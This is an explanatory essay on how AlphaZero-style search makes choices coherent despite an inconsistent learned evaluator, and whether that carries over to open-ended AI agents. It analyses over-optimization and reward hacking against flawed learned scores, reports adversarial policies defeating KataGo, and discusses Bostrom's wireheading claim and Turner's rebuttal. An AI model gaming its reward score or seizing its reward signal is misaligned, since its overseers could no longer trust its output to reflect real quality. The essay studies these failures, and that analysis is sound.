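# Board-game search as a model for coherence in open-ended AI agents

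## How search turns an inconsistent evaluator into a consistent player

AlphaZero is a computer program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it learned each game by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Earlier chess programs relied on knowledge that human experts had written in and refined over decades. In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it as the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong.

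AlphaZero uses a neural network to estimate who will win from a given position. Its search looks ahead through possible moves and runs the network on the positions it reaches. The network's estimates are often wrong and inconsistent with each other, but the whole program plays as if it had one steady goal.

If search can get steady, goal-directed play out of an inconsistent network, a similar arrangement might make AI agents behave more consistently on open-ended tasks, such as researching a question or running a long software project. Many of these agents also place a trained model with unreliable judgement inside a larger procedure that generates options and picks among them. The difficulty is that the rules of chess determine the result of every finished game, but no such rules determine whether a research report has succeeded.

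A system's evaluator is the part that scores a position, a partial solution or a finished result. AlphaZero has a learned evaluator, which is a trained model whose scores are estimates. The evaluator, the search and any check on real outcomes together form the composite, which makes the system's choices.

### What coherence means

Choices are coherent when they fit one stable ranking of outcomes. A diner who takes soup over salad, salad over pasta and pasta over soup is choosing in a cycle, and no ranking of the three dishes fits his choices. A ranking can usually be written as a utility function, which gives preferred outcomes higher numbers. Most real choices are gambles, and the usual standard for gambles is stricter. The chooser should always take the option with the highest expected value, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. In chess, the natural utilities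 are 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and something in between for a draw.

Coherence in this sense doesn't depend on which outcome a program ranks highest, so a program that steered every game towards its own defeat would be perfectly coherent. The definition also requires someone to fix the list of outcomes first. Any run of choices fits a ranking that puts exactly that run at the top, so with a fine enough description of outcomes, every agent counts as coherent. The rules of chess fix this list as win, draw or loss, but a request to find out why sales fell last year comes with no such list.

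A network that gives every position a number can't rank the moves available at one moment in a cycle, because numbers are ordered. But its valuations of different positions can still contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, report a chess engine that gave opposing valuations to equivalent boards. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, a game small enough to check the network on every legal position. The program played optimally, but on some positions its network recommended the winning move while predicting a loss. The largest errors were on positions rarely or never visited in training, and Grupen and colleagues concluded that search was masking these errors.

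Imposed coherence is coherence that the search or the surrounding design gives the composite and that the evaluator lacks on its own. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, provides a simple example. Rotating or mirroring a Go board doesn't change the position's value, but a network may score the eight versions differently. AlphaGo Zero's search therefore rotated or mirrored the board at random before each evaluation, and averaging the results smoothed out the differences. Silver and colleagues left this step out of AlphaZero because chess and shogi don't have the same symmetry.

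### How AlphaZero picks a move

For each position, the network returns a probability for every move and a single value. The probabilities are a first guess at which moves deserve attention. The value estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses these outputs to grow a tree of possible moves, mostly exploring the lines that look best so far. It grows the tree in many short passes, called simulations. The first three steps below make up one simulation, and the program takes the last step after running a set number of simulations.

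1. The search selects a path. Starting from the current position, it follows the most promising move at each position already in the tree until it reaches one that is new, or one where the game is over.
2. It evaluates that position. If the position is new and the game is still going, the network scores it. If it is a terminal state, where the rules fix the result, the search uses the true result in place of an estimate.
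3. It backs the score up the path. Every move on the path gains one visit, and the new score enters that move's average. Since a good position for one player is a bad one for the other, the sign flips at each level.
4. The program chooses. In match play it takes the move with the most visits.

"Most promising" has an exact meaning. From position s, the search follows the move a that maximises

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

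where Q is the average score found below the move so far, P is the network's probability for it, N counts visits, the sum runs over all moves b from that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. An untried move has N = 0 and so receives the full bonus in the second term. Each visit to it shrinks the bonus, and after many visits a move keeps its place only if Q is high.

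During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move. In its chess match against Stockfish, it examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and compensated by searching far more selectively.

AlphaZero scores a position by averaging the evaluations of the positions searched below it. Most strong chess programs before it used minimax, which assumes that each side always plays its best move and discards the scores of all other moves. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network better, because minimax carries the largest error up to the top of the tree, whereas errors tend to cancel in an average over many positions.

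### A worked example

The example uses the strict rule because it is easier to follow by hand. Scores always range from 0 (the program is certain to lose) to 1 (the program is certain to win). The program can play move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's score for the move | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Evaluator's scores after the opponent's two replies | 0.60 and 0.75 | 0.50 and 0.58 |
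| Value after a two-step search | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Value after a deeper search, with the checkmate rule | 0 | 0.50 |
| Value after a deeper search, without the checkmate rule | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The evaluator's scores are inconsistent here. The opponent will choose the reply that leaves the program at 0.60, so if the scores for the replies are right, A is worth 0.60, not 0.70. By the same reasoning, B is worth 0.50, not 0.55. A two-step search replaces 0.70 and 0.55 with 0.60 and 0.50. The scores are then consistent to the depth searched, and A is still ahead of B.

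Now let the search go deeper. Below the first reply to A it finds a forced checkmate against the program. The rules score that as 0, the opponent will certainly choose that reply, and A drops from 0.60 to 0. The program plays B. (A deeper search would normally change B's value as well; the example holds it still.)

Suppose instead that the program has no checkmate rule, and its evaluator has to score mated positions like any others. They may look much like the positions a few moves earlier, so say that it gives them 0.60. The search backs up the scores as before. Every number in the tree is consistent with the numbers below it, and A ranks above B however often the search is repeated, yet the program plays A and loses. Lookahead alone is enough to make the ranking consistent, but the program needs the checkmate rule to identify the mated positions as losses.

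With AlphaZero's averages, the same correction happens more gradually. Suppose ten simulations have gone through A: one scored A itself at 0.70, seven reached the first reply at 0.60, and two reached the second at 0.75. The average is 0.64. B's simulations, split in the same proportions, average 0.52. Each later simulation that reaches the mate adds a zero to A's average, and three of them lower it to 0.49, below B's. But one losing line among many harmless ones hardly changes the average until the search has visited it repeatedly. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, cite earlier experiments in which MCTS tended to misjudge positions like this, where the opponent has a short forced win.

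Under either rule, the agreement extends only to positions in the search tree. The evaluator's contradictions about later positions all remain, and the search for the next move, which reaches further into the game, may reverse the previous search's ranking.

### How results feed back into the network

Search corrects a score for a single decision without changing the network, which happens in training.

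AlphaZero begins with random settings and plays complete games against itself, with MCTS choosing the moves for both sides. When a game ends, the rules give its result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Each position from the game becomes a training example with two targets. The network's value v should have predicted z, and its move probabilities p should have matched π, the shares of visits that the search gave to each move. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

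(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. For example, a value of +0.4 in a game that ended in a loss gives a penalty of (−1 − 0.4)², or 1.96. The second term pulls the move probabilities towards the choices of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. The updated network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats. Training for chess took nine hours, during which 5,000 of Google's specialised processors generated 44 million games.

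The formula penalises errors in recommended moves and errors in predicted results separately, with no constraint that the two be consistent. Grupen and colleagues attribute the conflict between them to this missing constraint. The formula also doesn't require a position's value to agree with the values of the positions that follow it, because training compares each value only with the result of a game. Perfectly accurate values would agree, so training for accuracy can also produce consistency, but it does so most slowly on positions that self-play seldom reaches.

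The network guides the search that produces the visit shares π. Without the result z, which comes from outside the network, it would be learning only from its own evaluations, as revised by lookahead.

### The two jobs of the win condition

A win condition is the fixed rule that determines who has won a finished game. AlphaZero uses it in both search and training. When a simulation reaches a terminal state during search, the true result replaces the network's estimate. After each game, the result z is the training label used to correct the network.

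A system can train on real results without using them in its search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that trains on real results but always uses the network's value inside its search, even where the game is already over. The rule that determines the result doesn't have to come from a game either. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) presents AlphaProof, a program for finding mathematical proofs. It relies on the proof checker Lean as an exact verifier, a program that accepts a result if and only if it meets a formally stated condition. AlphaProof's search succeeds only when it finds a proof or disproof that Lean accepts, and those successes become training data.

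| System | Outcome check during search | Outcome labels for training | Where true results come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Yes | Yes | Rules of the game |
| MuZero | No | Yes | Rules of the game, applied to finished games |
| AlphaProof | Yes | Yes | Lean, the proof checker |
| A system with only a learned evaluator | No | None beyond the evaluator's original training data | Nothing in the running system |

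MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength at chess, shogi and Go, so a composite can evidently do without the outcome check if it has plenty of labels. In the worked example, a network trained on millions of finished games would probably score the mated positions close to 0 even without a rule for checkmate. Information about who won still enters the system, but it does so during training, through the labels.

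A system with only a learned evaluator may never check its choices against a known result. For example, an agent might draft ten versions of a market analysis and submit the one that a second model scores highest. Nothing in this procedure establishes which analysis was right. The second model may have been trained on people's ratings of earlier texts, which gives its scores some connection to what people want. But those ratings are fixed, and choosing the highest-scoring draft may well favour drafts unlike anything the raters saw.

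Many tasks fall somewhere between AlphaProof's and this one. Hubert and colleagues point to mathematics in ordinary language, where developers compare a model's final answer with a known solution, or its reasoning with a reference proof. The systems that compare the reasoning can't be fully trusted. These checks catch only some errors, and they work only on problems that somebody has already solved.

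### Five conclusions to test

One could draw five conclusions about open-ended agents by using AlphaZero as a model. Some depend on the win condition more than others, so some may carry over even if others don't.

1. The composite is more consistent than its evaluator. This looks the easiest to carry over, since in the worked example the search put the numbers in order with no checkmate rule at all. It does need a search that compares options by one set of scores, and many agents have nothing so orderly.

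2. More search brings choices closer to the intended goal. AlphaZero's playing strength rose with its thinking time, and there are proofs that common forms of MCTS find the best move if they can run without limit. But Nguyen and Ramanujan constructed artificial games in which more search leads to worse choices. With a learned evaluator there is the further danger of over-optimization, which is selection so strong against an imperfect score that the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

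3. Training corrects the evaluator's mistakes. In AlphaZero the corrections come from the results of finished games. An agent whose only feedback is another model's score can train for as long as its developers like and still keep every error that the two models share.

4. One can say what the composite is aiming at. For AlphaZero the answer is to win, and anybody can read it off the rules. For an agent that maximises a learned score, the candidates include what its developers meant, what the raters rewarded and what the scoring model happens to score highly. These can come apart.

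5. The composite is hard to exploit. A player with a stable goal and deep lookahead ought to leave an opponent few openings, and here there is already trouble inside board games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, an AlphaZero-style program and the strongest publicly available Go player of its time. They trained opponents that won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings, although the same opponents lost to human amateurs. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs to outplay any human, the attack still won 72% of the time.

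## What can be proved about search over a flawed evaluator

### Why consistency comes cheaply

A program that always takes the highest-scoring option chooses coherently as long as its scores stay fixed, because numerical scores rank every pair of options and rule out cycles. If it also weights the scores of possible outcomes by their probabilities, it meets the stricter expected-value standard for gambles.

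This argument does not depend on the scores being accurate. A program that ranked research reports by how often the letter "e" appears in them would be perfectly coherent. So even if the composite is more consistent than its evaluator, that is not evidence that the evaluator is right.

Some evaluators and search methods don't give each option a fixed score. A model that compares drafts in pairs may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the winner of a knockout tournament among the three then depends on the draw. The scores that MCTS produces change with the number of simulations. An exhaustive search to a set depth, using a numerical evaluator, has neither problem. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) show in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that looking h steps ahead is equivalent to looking one step ahead with an improved evaluator, whose scores already include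 h − 1 steps of lookahead. The improved evaluator gives each position a single number, so the search ranks the positions it could move to by one set of scores, even where the original evaluator's scores were inconsistent with each other.

A program with consistent scores can still abandon its plans. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) compares AlphaZero's design with model predictive control, a method that engineers have long used to run chemical plants. The controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, discards the rest and plans again. It can plan at every step to finish a job and still never finish it, as an example below shows.

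### Whether the search finds the best option

Exhaustive search is impossible in chess or Go, so programs sample the tree instead. The standard form of MCTS is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", which Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced. At each position it follows the move a that maximises

Q(a) + c · √(ln N / n(a))

where Q(a) is the average result below the move so far, N is the number of visits to the position, n(a) is the number of visits to the move, and c sets how much the search explores. AlphaZero's rule has the same shape, with a different bonus and the network's move probabilities added.

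Kocsis and Szepesvári treat the moves at each position in the tree as slot machines with unknown payouts. Their algorithm, UCT, must divide its simulations between the move with the best average so far and those it has hardly tried. The payouts drift, because a move's average improves as the search below it gets better at choosing moves. They start their proof at the bottom of the tree, where nothing drifts, and work upwards, arguing that if the averages settle at one level, they also settle at the level above. For a task with a fixed number of steps, the chance that UCT picks a wrong move at the top of the tree then falls to zero as the number of simulations grows.

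In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019), Shah, Xie and Xu found this proof incomplete. The logarithm in the bonus comes from the theory of slot machines with fixed payouts. They proved convergence for a search whose bonus instead grows as a power of the number of visits, and noted that AlphaGo Zero uses a bonus of a similar form.

In both proofs, the rewards come from a model of the task itself, so "best move" means the move with the highest true reward. If a developer replaces those rewards with a learned score, the proofs still hold, but UCT converges on the move that ranks highest under the learned score.

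Convergence can also be extremely slow. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) gives an example in which the search can stop at once for a reward of 0.95 or continue, and the reward for stopping falls by 0.05 at each step. The search receives the best reward, 1, only if it continues through all 20 steps. Early visits to the right path all return less than stopping at once, so UCT rarely tries it. The bonus is meant to make each move's score an upper limit on what the move could be worth, but Coquelin and Munos point out that it isn't a true upper limit when the early results are unrepresentative. The time UCT takes to find the best reward grows as a tower of exponentials whose height increases with the depth of the tree.

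*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the 2007 proof and extends it to AlphaZero's rule, assuming that the network gives both moves equal probability. For a depth of 20 and an ordinary exploration constant, its formula gives a lower bound of 2^256 simulations, or about 10^77. The paper prints a larger number for this case, but that number doesn't follow from the formula. Checking every path would take about a million steps.

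This example is weak evidence about ordinary play, because its best reward is as hard to find as possible, and a network that had learned to favour the right path would reach it far sooner. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) similarly argues that worst-case results don't explain why UCT plays Go well with a limited number of simulations. On random game trees, Kocsis and Szepesvári found that UCT needed about as many simulations as alpha-beta, the usual efficient form of minimax. Coquelin and Munos also designed a safer UCT that explores more near the top of the tree, but it can't take advantage of easy trees, because it samples both moves almost equally for a time that grows exponentially with depth. The theory therefore guarantees that search eventually finds the best move, but how soon depends on how the rewards are arranged in the task.

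### Errors that lookahead shrinks

Suppose the search is exhaustive to its set depth, so only the evaluator can cause mistakes. The agent collects a reward at every step, and a discount g, slightly below 1, gives each step's reward a little less weight than the one before. A position's true value is the discounted total the agent would collect from there by making the best choices. The evaluator's estimate of this value is never off by more than e.

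If the agent looks one step ahead, it compares actions by their immediate reward plus g times the evaluator's score for the next position. The evaluator's error can make one action look better by up to g·e and another look worse by the same amount, so a wrong choice loses at most 2·g·e. The agent may make the same mistake at every later step, so the discounted losses can add up to 2·g·e/(1 − g). *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), a paper on combining planning with learned values, states this bound as a standard lemma.

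Looking further ahead improves the scores before the agent compares them. One step of lookahead replaces a position's score with the best available sum of reward and discounted next score. The rewards are exact and the next scores are wrong by at most e, so the new score is wrong by at most g·e. After h − 1 such steps the error is at most g^(h−1)·e. Putting this into the one-step bound gives a maximum loss of

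2 · g^h · e / (1 − g)

which falls towards zero as h grows. For any evaluator with a limited error, an agent with finitely many positions and actions will eventually choose perfectly if it looks far enough ahead. This fits Bertsekas's remark that long lookahead is now thought to be the main reason for the success of AlphaZero-style chess programs, with the trained evaluator probably contributing less.

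### Errors that lookahead leaves alone

The derivation assumed that the agent estimates its rewards correctly. Suppose instead that it misjudges the reward of every step by up to d. Its estimate of any course of action over the whole task can then be wrong by up to d + g·d + g²·d + … = d/(1 − g). It may overrate the course it takes and underrate the best course by this much each, so even a perfect planner can lose up to 2d/(1 − g).

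More lookahead doesn't help here. Suppose every step offers a useful job worth 0.02 and a useless one worth nothing, and the agent scores both at about 0.01, with the useless job slightly higher. It will choose the useless job every time, whether it looks one step ahead or a thousand. With g = 0.99, it loses 0.02 × 100 = 2, which equals the bound. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves a one-step bound that covers both kinds of error, and its term for misjudged rewards is the same 2d/(1 − g).

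The table compares the two bounds for g = 0.99, e = 0.1 and d = 0.01.

| Steps of lookahead (h) | Maximum loss from an evaluator error of 0.1 | Maximum loss from a reward error of 0.01 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8 | 2 |
| 10 | 18.1 | 2 |
| 100 | 7.3 | 2 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 500 | 0.13 | 2 |

With one step of lookahead, the evaluator seems to be by far the bigger problem, but beyond about 230 steps, the small error in the rewards can do more damage.

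These are upper bounds, and the actual loss may be far lower. Suppose an agent can hand in a finished report now for a reward of 1, or wait a step for no reward and face the same choice again. Handing it in now is best, but the evaluator scores the waiting position at 1.1 when its true value is 1. With one step of lookahead, the agent values waiting at 0.99 × 1.1, or 1.089, so it waits. It makes the same choice at every later step and never hands in the report. With nine steps of lookahead, waiting still looks slightly better, at 1.005. With ten, waiting looks worth 0.995, so the agent hands in the report at once. The loss drops from 1 to 0 between nine and ten steps, while the bound stays near 18.

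Suppose instead that the evaluator is correct and the mistake is in the rewards. The agent credits itself with 0.011 for each step it spends polishing the report, although polishing is worth nothing. Polishing for another step looks worth 1.001 with one step of lookahead and 1.099 with 500, so the agent polishes forever, and more lookahead strengthens its preference for doing so. All its choices fit a stable ranking in which endless polishing comes first.

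In chess, the rules supply the rewards, so d, the bound on reward error, is zero. The network's errors are all in its value estimates, and lookahead can reduce them. In an open-ended agent, a learned score can serve as either a value estimate or the reward. When it predicts whether a half-written program will pass a fixed set of tests, it estimates a value, and running the tests can correct it. When it is the only grade for the finished report, it is the reward, and searching deeper does not remove its errors. Those errors need not accumulate, though. If the agent receives a single grade at the end, and that grade is wrong by at most d, the report with the highest grade is at most 2d worse than the best one available.

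Lookahead also requires predicting what each action will lead to. The rules of chess determine the result of each move exactly, but an agent that emails a supplier has to guess what happens next. The bound in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation* has a term for wrong predictions. If values range from 0 to 100, g is 0.99, and the predicted probabilities for each step are off by 0.01 in total, the term comes to 99, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) separates prediction errors from evaluator errors in its bound for longer lookahead, and argues that looking further ahead makes an agent more robust to certain errors than a one-step choice. But the estimated value of a distant position, reached by a chain of guesses, may be no more reliable than the evaluator's estimate for the current one.

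Chess has no discount either, so g = 1 and the formula divides by zero. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) gives a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps H. If every update of the agent's scores adds an error of at most e, choosing by h-step lookahead loses at most 2He/h. For a task of 100 steps and e = 0.1, the loss is at most 20 with one step of lookahead and at most 2 with ten.

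### What happens when a program picks the highest score

The error e in these bounds is the evaluator's largest error on any position. The average error would be easier to measure, but a search doesn't visit positions evenly. It favors high scores, and an option can score highly because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it. Usually both contribute to the winning score, so the chosen option tends to be worse than its score suggests, an effect statisticians call the optimizer's curse.

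Suppose an agent writes 100 drafts whose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft scores about 3.55 on average. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's score, which puts the winner's true quality at about 1.77.

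That is still much better than a random draft, which is worth 0 on average, but the gain is smaller than the winning score. An agent that could see true quality would get 2.51. If the errors had twice the standard deviation of the quality, only a fifth of the winning score would reflect true quality.

More selection keeps helping when the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed, but it stops helping when a few errors are very large. In the right-hand half of the table, one draft in a thousand contains something that makes the evaluator add 10 points to its score, regardless of the draft's quality.

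| Drafts | Winning score, normal errors | True quality | Winning score, with the rare flaw | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.25 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 12.13 | 1.06 |

With 100 drafts, the flaw seldom appears and does little harm. With 1,000, it probably appears at least once, and a flawed draft of ordinary quality outscores all the good ones. The winning score doubles, while the true quality falls by 40%. This is over-optimization, and a developer who saw only the scores would think the extra drafts were helping a lot. With 10,000 drafts, quality recovers slightly because there are about ten flawed drafts to choose from.

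*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves what happens to true quality in the limit, as an agent requires higher and higher scores from a flawed evaluator. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. When a sum of heavy-tailed quantities is huge, it is usually because of a single extreme value. Suppose the evaluator's errors have sufficiently heavy tails, true quality has lighter ones, and the two are independent. Then, as the required score rises, the average true quality of the drafts the agent accepts falls back to that of an unselected draft. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the average true quality grows without limit instead.

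The same division appears in the results on training. Developers often train a language model to raise a learned score while penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour. When the score's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can stay arbitrarily close to the original and get an enormous score without being any more useful.

Kwa and colleagues also examined whether real evaluators have light or heavy tails, using two reward models, which are evaluators trained on people's preferences between texts. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot-written passages looked roughly normal, but the pattern was less clear for random strings of text. A deliberate search for extreme scores raised the score from a typical 0.33 to only 2.24. These results point to light tails, although the experiments measured the scores and could only suggest the shape of the errors.

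The independence assumption is harder to defend, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. If the evaluator rewards confident claims and long reference lists, a draft of limited length that includes more of them has less room for analysis, so a larger error comes with lower quality. The light-tails theorem doesn't cover this case. Bounding the score also offers only limited protection. AlphaZero's values never exceed +1, but if the network gives a lost position +1, no won position can score higher.

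### When deeper search decides worse

In the early 1980s, researchers found games in which minimax chose worse moves the further it looked ahead. Nguyen and Ramanujan trace this lookahead pathology to work by Beal, Nau and Pearl on artificial games in which each final position was won or lost independently of the others.

This can happen in a simple model where each position offers two moves, 62% of positions at every level are wins for the player to move, and the evaluator misclassifies 1% of positions, independently. A position is lost for the player to move when both moves lead to positions that are wins for the opponent. If the evaluator misclassifies either of those positions, the lost position looks won, so the error rate for lost positions doubles to about 2%. A won position often has only one winning move, and misclassifying the position it leads to usually hides the win. Averaged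 over all positions, the error rate rises from 1% to about 1.2% after one step of lookahead, 1.5% after two and 3.4% after six.

The shrinking bound from earlier doesn't rule this out, because a misjudged position here is wrong by the full difference between a win and a loss, and no discount reduces that error as it moves up the tree.

Real games mostly avoid this pathology because neighbouring positions resemble each other. A player who is a rook ahead usually has several winning moves, and search goes wrong only if it misjudges all of them. Suppose that, in the calculation above, both moves win wherever one does. Two steps up, a 2% error in each of the two replies becomes a 0.04% chance that both are wrong. Nguyen and Ramanujan review later work in which researchers built artificial games with this kind of correlation and found that it was enough to remove the pathology from minimax. In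 2010, Nau and colleagues concluded that pathology is worst when positions offer many moves, when neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and when the evaluator uses only a few distinct scores. They found it in some chess endings and variants of the board game Kalah, but it wasn't common in real games.

Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether UCT suffers from it as well. Their games have an adjustable critical rate, which is the chance that a move other than the designated best one throws away a won position. At a critical rate of 1, every winning position has exactly one winning move. For these games they prove that UCT decides worse with more search even if the evaluator is perfect, provided that the exploration constant c is at least

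√(N³ / (2 ln N))

where N is the number of positions the search may visit. So large a constant forces UCT to explore all moves evenly. It then averages over everything below each move, and deep in the tree the share of won positions is nearly the same below a good move as below a bad one. The averages converge and UCT is left guessing.

The theorem's condition requires a very large c. For a search of 100 positions, c must be about 330, and for 10,000 positions, about 233,000. The standard analysis of UCT uses about 1.4. Because the required c grows with the search budget, no fixed value satisfies the condition for every budget. The theorem is therefore compatible with the convergence proofs, which fix c and let the search continue indefinitely.

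Their experiments are more worrying than the theorem. They generated 500 games for each setting, gave UCT between 10 and 100,000 simulations, and used scores resembling a chess engine's judgements. At a critical rate of 1, more search reduced accuracy for every exploration constant they tried. At 0.9, accuracy fell mainly when there were many moves and a lot of exploration, and at 0.5 the effect almost vanished. Finely graded scores didn't prevent the decline, although the 2010 analysis would suggest otherwise.

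They also estimated critical rates in chess, using deep Stockfish searches in place of the unknown true values. Between 40% and 50% of the sampled positions had a rate above 0.9. Yet AlphaZero plays better with more thinking time, so a high rate in many positions evidently isn't enough to make further search harmful. One likely reason is that the artificial games keep the same rate throughout, while a chess game moves between sharp and quiet positions. AlphaZero's network also steers the search towards plausible moves, whereas the theorem assumes even exploration.

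### Whether open-ended tasks have the protecting structure

Open-ended tasks look poorly suited to search because they offer so many moves. A chess position offers a few dozen, while an agent writing a report can continue any paragraph in countless ways. The scores are often coarse too, for example when a model grades drafts from 1 to 10.

How similar neighbouring options are in value depends on the task. Changing a sentence in a long report rarely changes its quality much, and a programmer can usually repair a clumsy function later. In such work most nearby options are about equally good, so a search can misjudge a few of them without much harm. But a mathematical argument fails if one step is false, and an agent that deletes the only copy of a database can't recover by working well afterwards. Mistakes in a project may do little harm for days before a single decision determines the outcome,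 much as in a chess game.

Similarity has a drawback when the evaluator is a trained model. The calculations above assumed that the evaluator's errors are independent, so an error on one continuation doesn't make an error on the next more likely. But a trained evaluator tends to repeat its errors on similar inputs. If it overrates a sales analysis that confuses correlation with cause, it will probably overrate every later version too, and the scores of two hundred continuations will all be too high. In a game, the search eventually reaches a finished position, where the rules determine the result and expose the error. The sales analysis may never reach a point where something other than the evaluator can show whether it is right.

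Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting the quality of decisions against the amount of search before relying on UCT in a new field. For chess, they could use a much stronger search to mark each decision right or wrong. A developer who wanted the same plot for an agent that writes market analyses would need a way to tell good decisions from bad without using the agent's own evaluator.

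## What has been argued from AlphaZero about future agents

### Whether AlphaZero pursues its reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to a numerical reward for its actions. AlphaZero's reward is the result of the game. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that such methods typically create a system that seeks to maximise its reward. He expected a more intelligent system of this kind to tend towards wireheading, or taking control of the reward signal.

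Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, called this nonsense. His argument starts from what the reward does in training. In a common family of methods, a model takes action a in situation s and receives a reward r. The training procedure then changes the model's parameters by

α · (r − b) · ∇ log p(a|s)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the action, ∇ log p points in the direction that raises this probability fastest, α sets the step size, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward. A reward above b makes the action more likely next time, and a reward below b makes it less likely. The reward only scales the update, so the trained model needn't represent it at all, let alone plan to get more of it. Turner added that nobody had yet used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally seeks to maximise reward.

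AlphaZero is a harder case, because its search also uses the result of the game whenever a simulation reaches a finished position. A commenter on Turner's essay complained that arguments like Turner's treat planning programs as a nuisance and leave them to a footnote. The commenter described AlphaZero's network as a cache, which saves the search from working out answers again but doesn't change what it calculates. With enough time, the search would expand the whole game tree, replace every estimate with a true result and choose moves only by who wins.

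Turner replied that training an evaluator on a reward, and then improving it with a search that relies on the same evaluator, doesn't make the whole system optimise the reward. The system might instead optimise something that correlated with reward in the past, such as capturing pieces. He would call a program reward-driven if most of its strength came from searching on the reward itself, but he didn't think this was true of AlphaZero, which he described as still extremely good without its search.

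The commenter's best evidence is how Go programs play. They give up territory to make a win safer when they are ahead, and take big risks when they are behind. Suppose one move wins by 20 points with 80% probability, another wins by half a point with 95% probability, and both otherwise lose by 5. The first has an average margin of 15 points and the second about 0.2, yet a program that maximises its chance of winning plays the second. This is good evidence that these programs don't pursue territory. It doesn't settle the dispute with Turner, because a network trained only on wins and losses would also score the second move higher, with or without a search.

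Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides assuming different amounts of search. At the speed it ran in its match against Stockfish, AlphaZero examines about 4.8 million positions a minute. If every position offered 30 moves, it could search every line four moves deep, counting both players' moves. If it considered only three plausible moves per position, it could search about 13 deep. Chess games often last 80 or more moves by the same count, so in the opening almost every score in the tree comes from the network. The commenter is right about what happens as search grows without limit, which is the case the convergence proofs describe. But Turner is right that at AlphaZero's actual budget, the program picks its early moves by learned estimates.

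The commenter answered this too, arguing that the estimates themselves derive from results and that training eventually corrects them. A network that overvalued captures, for example, would lose games and learn to value captures less. But training corrects estimates mainly for positions that come up often, as the errors of the tic-tac-toe network showed.

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an essay on what it means for an agent to have a goal, describes a thought experiment that helps distinguish the two views. Two programs play identical, perfect tic-tac-toe, one by searching with minimax and the other by looking up each position in a table. If someone reverses the rule so that three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays perfectly, but the lookup program loses to almost anyone.

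If someone reversed the checkmate rule inside AlphaZero's search, so that the player who gives checkmate loses, but left its network unchanged, its play would depend on how much it could search. With unlimited search, it would play the new game perfectly. With a minute per move, it would first steer towards positions that were good under the old rule, and change course only once its search reached checkmates. MuZero's search doesn't use the rules about who has won, so it would keep playing the old game until someone retrained it.

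Assuming that AlphaZero is trying to win predicts its play well under the rules it trained on, but less well when the rules change. An open-ended agent meets unfamiliar situations much more often than a chess program does. Even if its developers know exactly what they rewarded, they can't assume that the agent will pursue it in a new situation.

### Search and training as a general recipe

Another participant in the discussion of Turner's essay argued that search was not AlphaGo's main innovation. AlphaGo's developers used a known search method to generate training data, which in turn improved the search. This loop doesn't obviously depend on a board game. A developer could let a language model write many drafts, check them with tools and pick the best, then train the model to produce an answer of that quality on the first attempt. Researchers call this last step distillation. The improved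 model then writes the next set of drafts.

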